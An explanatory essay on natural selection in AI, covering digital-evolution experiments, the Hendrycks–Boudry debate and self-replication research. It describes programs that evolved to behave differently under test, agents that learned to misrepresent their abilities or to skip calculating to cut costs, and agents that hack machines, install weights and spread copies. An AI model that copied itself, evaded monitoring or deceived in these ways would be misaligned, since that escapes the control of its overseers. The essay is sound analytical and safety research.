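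The tasks sped up this replacement but did not cause it, since the compact replicators took over even in runs without tasks. They also survived random mutations better. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, a different, more complicated copying loop evolved. It reliably took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without them it had not finished taking over after ten million rounds.

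The deduction for extra steps applied when a program took its test but not when it met another program, and this had an unplanned effect. Many programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer, and in a minority of runs they halted only during tests. One of the processor's storage slots held the test input, which was nearly always above zero, during a test and zero during an encounter. Programs whose halt instruction depended on that slot saved steps in the test and could still copy themselves in the encounter. A 32-byte program can thus evolve to behave differently under test without understanding what a test is, if tests carry a penalty and some signal distinguishes them from other situations.

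How the areas were connected also mattered. When Cicala and colleagues gave the entire population one polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32, all simple. The divided population did much better if about one encounter in 20 was with a program drawn from anywhere, because solutions to easy polynomials could then reach areas with harder ones and serve as a starting point. Programs solved only the very simplest polynomials when there was no exchange between areas, and they did worse on the harder ones again when half of all encounters involved exchange.

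Populations solved more of the hard arithmetic tasks when the computer copied one program over another than when the programs had to evolve their own copying. Self-replication seems to be a burden on programs meant to be useful, since it takes up room and sometimes goes wrong.

### When stealing limits itself

A program can also gain an advantage by taking what another program needs. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave 16,384 random Z80 programs an energy supply and an instruction for stealing energy from each other. Each program received 24 units per round and used one for every instruction it ran. When two programs met, both ran at once in a shared memory, and each one's chance of running the next instruction equalled its share of their combined energy. A program that stole energy received only 80% of what its partner lost.

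The shortest copier the researchers could write by hand needs 11 instructions. If both programs copy that efficiently and each theft takes 16 units, one encounter changes their energy as follows.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program doesn't steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing energy, whatever its partner does. But two programs that steal from each other gain 19.6 units in total, compared with 26 for two that do not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In its standard form, where partners meet at random and remember nothing, selection favours stealing.

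In the simulations, stealing stayed rare, even with random partners and no memory. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and copying. Thieves drain the pair's energy, so both programs slow down, and a thief that takes too much may run out before it has finished copying itself. Programs that don't steal build up reserves over several rounds. In one recorded encounter, such a program used its greater speed to overwrite a thief in the middle of its code.

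The waste in stealing cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers varied the thief's share of the stolen energy from 25% to 95%, thieves made up between 17% and 21% of the population on average, with no clear trend. A simplified model suggests that the timing of copying matters. If a program's energy after an encounter determines whether it gets to copy, thieves take over because stolen energy counts immediately. They lose that benefit if energy before the encounter is used instead, and the other programs take over. When the timing could evolve too, programs that didn't steal won as long as mutual theft did not increase the total energy, and they kept a substantial share of the population even when it did.

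Restraint was also fragile when some places on the grid received much more energy than others. Populations in which programs met random partners ended up with simple, low-energy replicators. Those in which programs met only their neighbours kept more energy and developed more complex code.

Theft among real machines would often escape these limits. A thief in the simulation has to copy itself over its victim, using energy from the pool it has just depleted. A program that took over a rented server could copy itself to a different one, so depleting the first server's resources would not slow it down. Jha and colleagues also use "cooperation" narrowly. Their cooperative programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners and refrain only from destroying energy that programs could use, and nothing in the experiment would make them leave energy for outsiders.

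### Too many copying errors, and too few

Selection can only preserve what copying transmits. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a replicator's instructions can be before errors destroy them. Suppose the best variant makes σ copies for each copy that an average rival makes, its instructions contain L units (letters of RNA or characters of code), and each unit has a chance u of going wrong. The chance that a copy is exact is then

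(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

The best variant holds its place only if its exact copies still outnumber those of an average rival, so σ × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

L < ln σ / u

This limit is called the error threshold. With σ = 10 and one error per thousand units copied, it is about 2,300 units. Raising σ to 100 only doubles it to 4,600, while keeping σ at 10 and making errors ten times rarer raises it to 23,000. Above the threshold, even a greatly superior variant is lost among damaged copies of itself.

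Hintze's first replicator was 1,791 characters long and produced exact copies about 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, it made about one per 5,000 characters, which puts the limit for σ = 10 at around 12,000 characters. The deliberately poor copier was much closer to failure, leaving only about 1.3 exact copies on average. Its population would probably have shrunk if that average had been below one. In the first three generations after the ancestor, only 7 to 12 of the 100 members worked.

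Ordinary file copying avoids this difficulty because computers detect and correct errors, so u is practically zero and a file can be as long as the disk allows. But then no new variants appear. Biological selection also pushes error rates down, but not to zero, partly because greater accuracy takes more of an organism's resources. Copying software perfectly usually takes fewer resources than copying it with errors.

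Hintze saw this happen in a system where mutation was supposed to continue. Each model's 10,761 weights served as its genome, and the model wrote a program that copied them with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and favoured models whose programs also contained a good block-catching controller. At the highest rate, a copy had about one changed weight on average, and most populations died out as damage accumulated. Average block-catching performance started at 50% and rose to no more than 60% at any of the four mutation rates.

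Twelve of the populations at the highest rate survived. In each, a mutation had independently put the characters "#0" into the line of code that altered the weights. The computer ignores whatever follows a # sign, so from then on the program copied the weights without changing them. Its descendants took over because none carried a new fatal mutation. When Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations he tested died out.

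Selection for reliable copying had therefore removed the source of further change, leaving the models with a mediocre controller. The lineage that evolved a perfect controller avoided this because it contained code that varied only the controller and left the copying instructions mostly intact. A real machine lineage would need a similar division to keep adapting, and Hintze had to design this one in.

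### From small programs to large models

A 32-byte program is far smaller than even a small commercial language model, whose weights fill more than a gigabyte. Experiments with small self-copying programs are still good evidence of what selection can do without planning. The programs lost functions that nobody rewarded, used other programs' code to copy themselves, and behaved differently when tested. Large AI systems that copied themselves with variation could do the same without bad intentions.

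It is much harder to learn from such worlds how likely any of this is, or how fast it would happen. The researchers choose how much of a resource is wasted when it is stolen and which programs may overwrite others, and those choices can reverse the result. The size of the simulation can also affect what evolves. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of up to 60,000 agents with small neural networks. The agents had to find food and water, and received no reward except survival and offspring. Some behaviours appeared only when the world and the population were large enough. For instance, agents with a compass evolved long trips inland for food, but less reliably in small worlds. So if predators fail to evolve in a small simulation, that is weak evidence that they wouldn't evolve in a bigger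 one.

The biggest difference may be how much computation each generation takes. To measure this, Hintze had a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reproduce by teaching. The model is one of the smallest available, with 0.6 billion parameters, and he first had to train it to write out a replicator's genome. The genome collected text that the parent generated and trained a new network, starting from random weights, to make the same predictions as the parent.

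Training one child on about 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) took three days on a high-end graphics card for home computers, or two days on a rented data-centre processor for $100 to $200. The child could write out the genome well enough that most of its own offspring would work. But on standard tests, it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. More training would help, though possibly not for long. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's lead, but a straight line, with no levelling off, fits the data equally well.

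Hintze estimates that training one generation of 100 better-taught children, each on five times as much text, would occupy one home graphics card for about four and a half years. The takeover calculation needed 48 generations. He also expects each generation to lose more of what the original knew. Teaching is practical only for models too small to invent a replicator. The smallest model that wrote one had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he copied.

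These obstacles apply to rebuilding a model from scratch. Copying the weight file avoids them all because it is quick and loses nothing. Variation could then come from training each copy further on text that its lineage passed on and altered. Hintze regards this as the main remaining possibility but did not test it. The changes would not have to be random, and far fewer of them should be fatal than in the small programs because most of the model would stay intact. AI companies already copy models and train the copies further, but people choose both the changes and the versions that survive.

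## Is human-directed AI development already a form of natural selection?

The way companies develop AI already loosely meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and few people in the debate deny that. They disagree about whether this helps predict what the resulting systems will be like. Natural selection can spread traits that nobody would choose, such as a parasite's ability to take over its host, while dog breeders mostly get the traits they pick.

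### From competition to selfishness

The best-known case for worry comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, he concludes, the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

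Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. The lancet liver fluke, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both, but the fluke understands none of this. Hendrycks says an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense. The conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a popular and harmless product could also count as selfish if it put people out of work.

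His first premise rests on competition among firms and armies. A company that lets AI agents make decisions without checking each one saves time and wages, so its rivals have to follow or lose business. The checks disappear gradually, as months pass without a mistake. Variation arises because every buyer adapts agents to its own purposes. Heredity can occur without copying a file, because even a model trained from scratch reuses the designs, data and training methods that worked before.

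Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Modern models learn their own methods, and some of their abilities surprise their developers. Developers accepted this because the new models performed better. This history shows that firms will give up transparency for performance, but opaque systems aren't necessarily selfish.

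To support the second premise, he imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is useful. Agents could also gain advantages without any wish to survive. A company is less likely to switch off an agent that runs half its daily operations than one it can easily do without. An agent that only appears useful may also stay in use as long as its owner can't tell the difference. Hendrycks argues that one careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers will supply the agents that spread.

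The lawbreaking example depends on the penalties, though. Suppose an agent earns an extra 10 units on each of 100 illegal deals, and the authorities catch one and impose a fine of 2,000. Its owner ends up 1,000 worse off than with the obedient agent. The unscrupulous agent wins only if it can predict which offences will go unpunished, or if the fines are too small.

### Who does the selecting?

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to the argument that it does. He wrote that, at least in the early days, people will use and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since they don't look for ruthless employees. He added that people can tie what an AI system gets to its results, as employers do with staff they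 can't watch all day, and that they would stop investing in a system that still did no work.

Cowen's larger complaint was that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without a formal model, although biology and economics are full of suitable ones. Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, but uses it mainly to show that evolution doesn't depend on genes. It is also useful for working out what a model would have to settle. For any trait z,

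change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of successors a system leaves, and w̄ is its average. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors, and E is the average over all systems. This term covers any change to the trait during copying, including deliberate changes by developers.

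Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and 50 of them bluff by reporting unfinished work as finished. Customers can't always tell, so on average the company makes 1.2 copies of each bluffer and 0.8 of each honest agent. The next generation has 60 bluffers and 40 honest agents, so the first term is +0.10. But if developers test the new agents and retrain a quarter of the bluffers to be honest, 45 bluffers are left and the second term is −0.15. Bluffing has declined even though bluffers left more copies. If the developers had retrained only a tenth of the bluffers, 54 would have remained and bluffing would have spread.

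Hendrycks expects the first term to be positive for traits like bluffing, while Cowen expects it to be negative as long as people choose what pleases them. The equation can't settle this disagreement because it holds for any values. It does show that customers' preferences alone don't establish Cowen's conclusion, since customers may prefer a bluffer they haven't caught. An advantage for bluffers doesn't establish Hendrycks's conclusion either if developers quickly find and correct them.

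### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places a population on several scales instead of asking whether it evolves by natural selection. These scales include how accurately its members copy themselves, whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can score high on some scales and low on others. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations.

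AI development differs greatly from typical natural selection in biology. A plant or animal inherits nearly everything from its parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and from much older products, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also redesign a system completely in one step. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with some foresight decide which systems survive.

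Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers a farmer breeding sheep, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in the wild. Dogs have also gone through variation, heredity and differential reproduction, and many breeds became meek because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

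Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that test today, but that doesn't mean they are safe. An army that bred AI systems to be lethal would control their reproduction completely, as breeders of fighting dogs do.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition generally makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe and partly because of regulation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the lawsuits contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades.

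The airline comparison works best for faults that customers can see. A crash is public, investigators usually find its cause, and the passengers are among the victims. An AI agent that misleads outsiders may do no harm to the company that owns it, and the company and the victims may never find out. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list the ways it can fail, and that engineers understand the inside of a modern model much less well than the inside of a reactor. But they reply that breeders improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although some results, such as poisonous potatoes, were unpleasant surprises.

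One objection is that a clever system might see through the test and behave well only until its release. One reply is that this objection is circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. That reply seems too quick. The 32-byte programs that evolved to halt only during tests had no motives, so a trait that appears only outside the test can survive selection without a plan behind it.

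Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for many generations, selection could make them seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call such systems "feral", the word for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That wouldn't necessarily help people, who would have lost control of the systems' reproduction either way.

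### Can a breeder stay in control of something bred for intelligence?

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios that Müller and colleagues described in *PNAS* in April 2026 correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI. But they think the breeder's position is much weaker with AI than with animals. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't affect whether the animals can be kept in a field. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over animals. According to the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selecting AI for intelligence should make it harder to control.

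In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability and the desire to dominate are separate. But a chess program only chooses moves. An agent that gets better at overcoming obstacles on a company's network will probably also get better at overcoming security measures. Even in the breeder scenario, a careless owner who copies the agents that finish the most tasks may produce more copies of those that ignore an inconvenient restriction.

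The *PNAS* paper also warns that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose self-copying programs each make 20 copies, and security software destroys 99% of the copies of an ordinary program but only 90% of the copies of an evasive one. An ordinary program then leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, and an evasive one leaves 2. This gives the evasive program a tenfold advantage that it would not have if the software destroyed nothing.

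In the same example, though, the ordinary programs die out, so the outcome depends on whether an evasive variant appears first. A group of 1,000 ordinary programs makes about 25,000 copying attempts before it disappears. If one attempt in a million produces an evasive variant, the chance of getting one is only about 2.5%. A group of a million programs would produce about 25, and at least one would probably take hold. Imperfect control can therefore work while there are few programs, but it becomes much less reliable after they have spread.

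Müller and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that the reproduction of AI systems should remain under complete, central human control. This would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, copy and change. They cite these models as evidence against Boudry and Friederich's picture of domestication, because many users, hobbyists and competitors now decide which versions spread. A company might select for obedience, but a social media platform might then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter.

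Boudry replies that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds, and their different aims made it less likely that everything would evolve in the same direction. He regards a criminal who improves a harmful AI system as a breeder with bad intentions. His argument is persuasive for traits on which the people selecting AI systems disagree. But nearly all of them want low running costs, and none can select against faults they can't see, so selection could still push different lineages the same way.

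Whether we call the process breeding or natural selection makes little difference to the people it harms, but the distinction affects what can be done about the harm. A government can regulate a platform that selects addictive systems, but programs that spread by themselves have no comparable body behind them to regulate.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry condensed his reply into a commentary that *PNAS* published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry pointed out that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had spread in wild animals for a very long time, whereas every AI system so far has developed under human control.

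Müller and colleagues replied by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argued that breeding can go wrong even when people control it completely, because developers can only observe what a complex system does, and a limited number of tests may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. They meant the Wuhan comparison as a point about prevention, since in their view people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

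Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, though the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that developers can judge AI systems only by their behaviour, but says that dog breeders were in the same position. The comparison leaves out the scale of a possible failure, since a breeder who misjudges a puppy ends up with one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may already be running thousands of copies of it.

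Boudry's main argument is that deceiving people does not affect how widely a deployed language model spreads, whereas a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring when it fools a bird. He thinks apparent deception is the model imitating people in its training text. That may be correct for a single conversation, but it is less clearly correct for a product, because companies keep, copy and retrain models partly according to how users respond, and a user who believes a false answer may rate it highly. Boudry expects developers to notice deception and train it away. If they do, the second term in the Price equation (change through retraining) outweighs the first (selection), but this depends on how well developers detect deception.

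The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest between these agents and security software, as with malware, rather than the end of the world.

### Selection in a small market

Much of this dispute has lacked experiments. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether payment alone can make AI agents evolve traits that nobody asked for. They set up markets of 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

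In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to calculate something like (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and in the other each token the agent wrote cost one unit, whether the answer was right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt after being told to vary the prompt of an agent chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors.

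At the start, the typical agent was about equally unfit for both markets. In the market where errors cost money, it got 37% of its answers right and lost an average of about 215 units a round. In the market where tokens cost money, it used about 309 tokens per answer and lost an average of about 209 units a round. In either market it would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To make a profit, it needed to get more than 80% of its answers right in the first market or use fewer than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

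Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version without money ten times. In each round of the neutral version, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
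| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral version measures the effect of rewriting without selection, which is the second term of the Price equation. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant across the ten runs, but rewriting may well tend to produce longer and more careful prompts. If so, that tendency accounts for part of the rise to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, selection brought accuracy down to 10% despite any such tendency.

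Accuracy fell there because it is correlated with token use. Language models get more sums right when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across the 1,751 agents in all three conditions, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. Selection on one of two correlated traits also changes the other. The market removed agents that wrote a lot, and most of those were the agents that calculated properly. The survivors had inherited instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

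This result didn't require anyone to aim for it. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about how the market paid agents, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 agents in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Even then, selection hadn't finished, because an average agent that used 160 tokens was still losing 60 units a round.

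The result supports Müller and colleagues on one point, because the experimenters controlled all the copying and the market still produced agents that were useless at arithmetic. But it doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, because the survivors had no drive for power, and a customer who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying for them.

Checking would have favored the careful agents only if the penalty for errors had been large enough. The careful agents in the first market used 443 tokens and had a 6% error rate, while the silent agents in the second used 160 tokens and had a 90% error rate. If a market charged for both tokens and errors, the fine for an error would have to exceed the price of about 340 tokens before the careful agents lost less money than the silent ones. If the customer checked only one answer in ten, the fine would have to exceed the price of about 3,400 tokens.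 Companies that pay by the token for work they rarely verify may unknowingly be running a version of the second market.

Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction and other settings in a pilot. The agents also couldn't trade or communicate. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection of this kind can happen, but it provides little evidence of how common it is.

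Two experiments found that competition can lead to harmful behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained agents to compete for an audience's approval, and the agents also behaved more harmfully in other respects. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent what they could do, and won more contracts that way. Neither result required some agents to leave more copies than others, so the experiments don't show that the behaviour spreads through a population.

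The same selection rule can make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the model they are built on. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a repeated game in which they could donate to one another, and kept the best-scoring half in each of ten generations. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those built on GPT-4o became less so. However, the experiment had no comparison run without selection, so the effect of selection can't be separated from changes in how each generation wrote its strategies.

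### Do newer models win their places?

Old AI models disappear quickly, which looks like natural selection. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer once dominated, partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it, but it became slow and failed on many websites, and people left. Microsoft eventually replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Customers' choices made one design less common and another more common, even in a competitor's products.

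Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with variants of itself. When an AI company switches every customer to a new version on a fixed date, it removes good and bad copies of the old one alike. The old copies don't differ in how many successors they leave, so in the Price equation all of the change comes from what the developers altered. Selection has more room to operate between companies, because customers can move to a rival and other firms can imitate whatever attracted them.

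Evidence of selection would have to show which features made customers switch models and whether later models inherited those features. Counting how often a new model takes the lead on capability tests would not distinguish selection from human-directed development, because scheduled releases alone could change the lead every month. Test scores also measure what a model can do, not how many copies of it are running.

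Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose records that would help answer this question. Developers of powerful agents would record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and modified weights, as a breeder keeps a pedigree. Regulators could then check five properties: whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in them, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can access outside itself. The simulated market had heritable prompts, a source of variation and strong selection, and it created new agents without anyone's approval. But a script did the copying, and the agents' only tool was for submitting an answer.

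## Could machines copy and support themselves without people?

In the simulated market, a script copied the agents and the experimenters paid for the computing. A machine population that nobody ran would have to copy itself, obtain hardware for the copies, keep them running (by earning money or by running at someone else's expense), and survive attempts to remove it. An AI system that copies itself perfectly but has no processor can't run, and one that can pay its bills but can't replace lost copies eventually dies out.

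### Making a copy

An AI agent consists of a weight file, a program that runs the model, and a program that connects the model to its tools. To copy itself, it has to duplicate all three and start the programs. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

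A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI agents had made complete copies of themselves. They put an agent on a computer with enough processors to run two large models and told it to replicate itself there. A trial succeeded only if the copy worked, ran separately from the original, and was made without human help. An agent that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one that used Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in five. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a supposed conflict between programs.

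Pan and colleagues tested only whether AI agents could copy themselves, since the agents already had the files, the hardware and permission to use both. They still warned of an uncontrolled population of AIs. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), again claimed that AI systems had passed the red line of self-replication.

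Copying is now the easiest of the four abilities for open-weight models. An agent that runs on a company's private model can't copy that model, because the weights stay on the company's servers. If the agent copies everything it can reach, both versions still rely on those servers, and the company can cut off both at once. The agent could try to train a new model, but Hintze found that this takes days of processor time even for a very small one.

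### Getting hardware to run it on

An agent can rent hardware or break into it. RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes simplified versions of passing a financial company's identity checks and buying processor time. On the 11 tests covered in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and processors, and struggled to install themselves on the processors and keep access to them. The institute thought success in the real world was unlikely at that point.

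Scores on separate tests also overstate how often a model can complete all the steps in a row. If copying takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, it completes all four only 13% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California. In each run, an agent had to break into another computer on a test network, put a model on it and get the model to answer requests. The table gives the results for seven of the ten models.

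| Model | Whose weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
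| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% within a year is weaker evidence of self-copying than it sounds, because only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

The rise came from models getting better at the ordinary work of moving a very large file and setting up software, not from better hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 of them and got the model working in 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse. The AI Security Institute had also found models weakest at this ordinary work. Developers are training their models to do this kind of work for customers, so I expect models to keep getting better at it whether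 or not anyone wants them to copy themselves.

Air and colleagues built the targets to be easy to break into, with a single weakness each and no further defences, and told the agent which machine to attack. The targets also had the powerful processors that the model needed, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with such processors that are also reachable and badly protected. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

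Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without further human help. This was a single chain, so it doesn't show how often such spread would succeed. In a separate three-stage series, they restarted Qwen3.5-122B from a successful copy at each stage. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs at the three stages. At those rates, a chain that gets one attempt per stage would complete all three about once in 900 tries.

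Palisade's public simulator extrapolates from these measurements. As The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports, it shows Opus producing 13,000 copies in twelve hours if targets never run out, a figure the researchers call an upper limit. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt each 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 sixteen times in twelve hours:

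1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

But in the experiment, Opus left behind copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time at best. At that rate, the same formula gives 1.19¹⁶, or about 16 copies. The forecast for the first night is about 800 times larger if the copies are as capable as the original. More capable models than Opus 4.6 have since come out, though, and the larger forecast would apply if anyone obtained the weights of one.

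### Smaller models on household devices

The shortage of suitable processors matters less if the model is small. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI developer Anthropic, looked at internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, whereas a programmer usually has to prepare ordinary malware for each type.

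Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Those tests left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They could then pass the simplified tests, which is easier than spreading through real homes. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Worms without any AI have infected devices like these for years.

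Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that copies of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier copies, and that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Even exact copies of a weight file can carry different notes and pass them on, which creates inherited differences that selection could act on. The test showed improvement through accumulated experience, but showing natural selection would require a further test in which several lineages compete for the same devices.

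All these agents had instructions to copy themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether agents would do so unprompted. The AI Security Institute had found no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their assigned work came under pressure and they had access to a group of servers. An independent population could arise even if most models lack this tendency, since one person could start it with a single instruction.

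### Paying for every running copy

A processor that rents for $3 an hour costs

3 × 24 × 365 = $26,280 a year

and an agent would have to earn that for every copy it kept running. Air and colleagues give prices for the hardware in their tests. Qwen3.6-27B needs one processor at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Qwen3.5-122B needs two faster ones, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year.

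Income therefore sets a carrying capacity. If independent agents could sell $10 million worth of work a year in total, that would support at most 380 copies running around the clock at $3 an hour each, however fast they copied themselves.

Even that income would be hard to get. Anybody can download an open-weight model and rent a processor for it, so competition pushes the price of the model's work down towards the cost of running it. An independent copy would compete with thousands of identical copies whose owners have bank accounts, a legal identity and a reputation, and whom customers can sue. It would need a skill that the others lack, or would have to take work that they refuse, such as fraud. This makes crime a more plausible source of income for such agents than honest work, even if the model has no tendency towards it.

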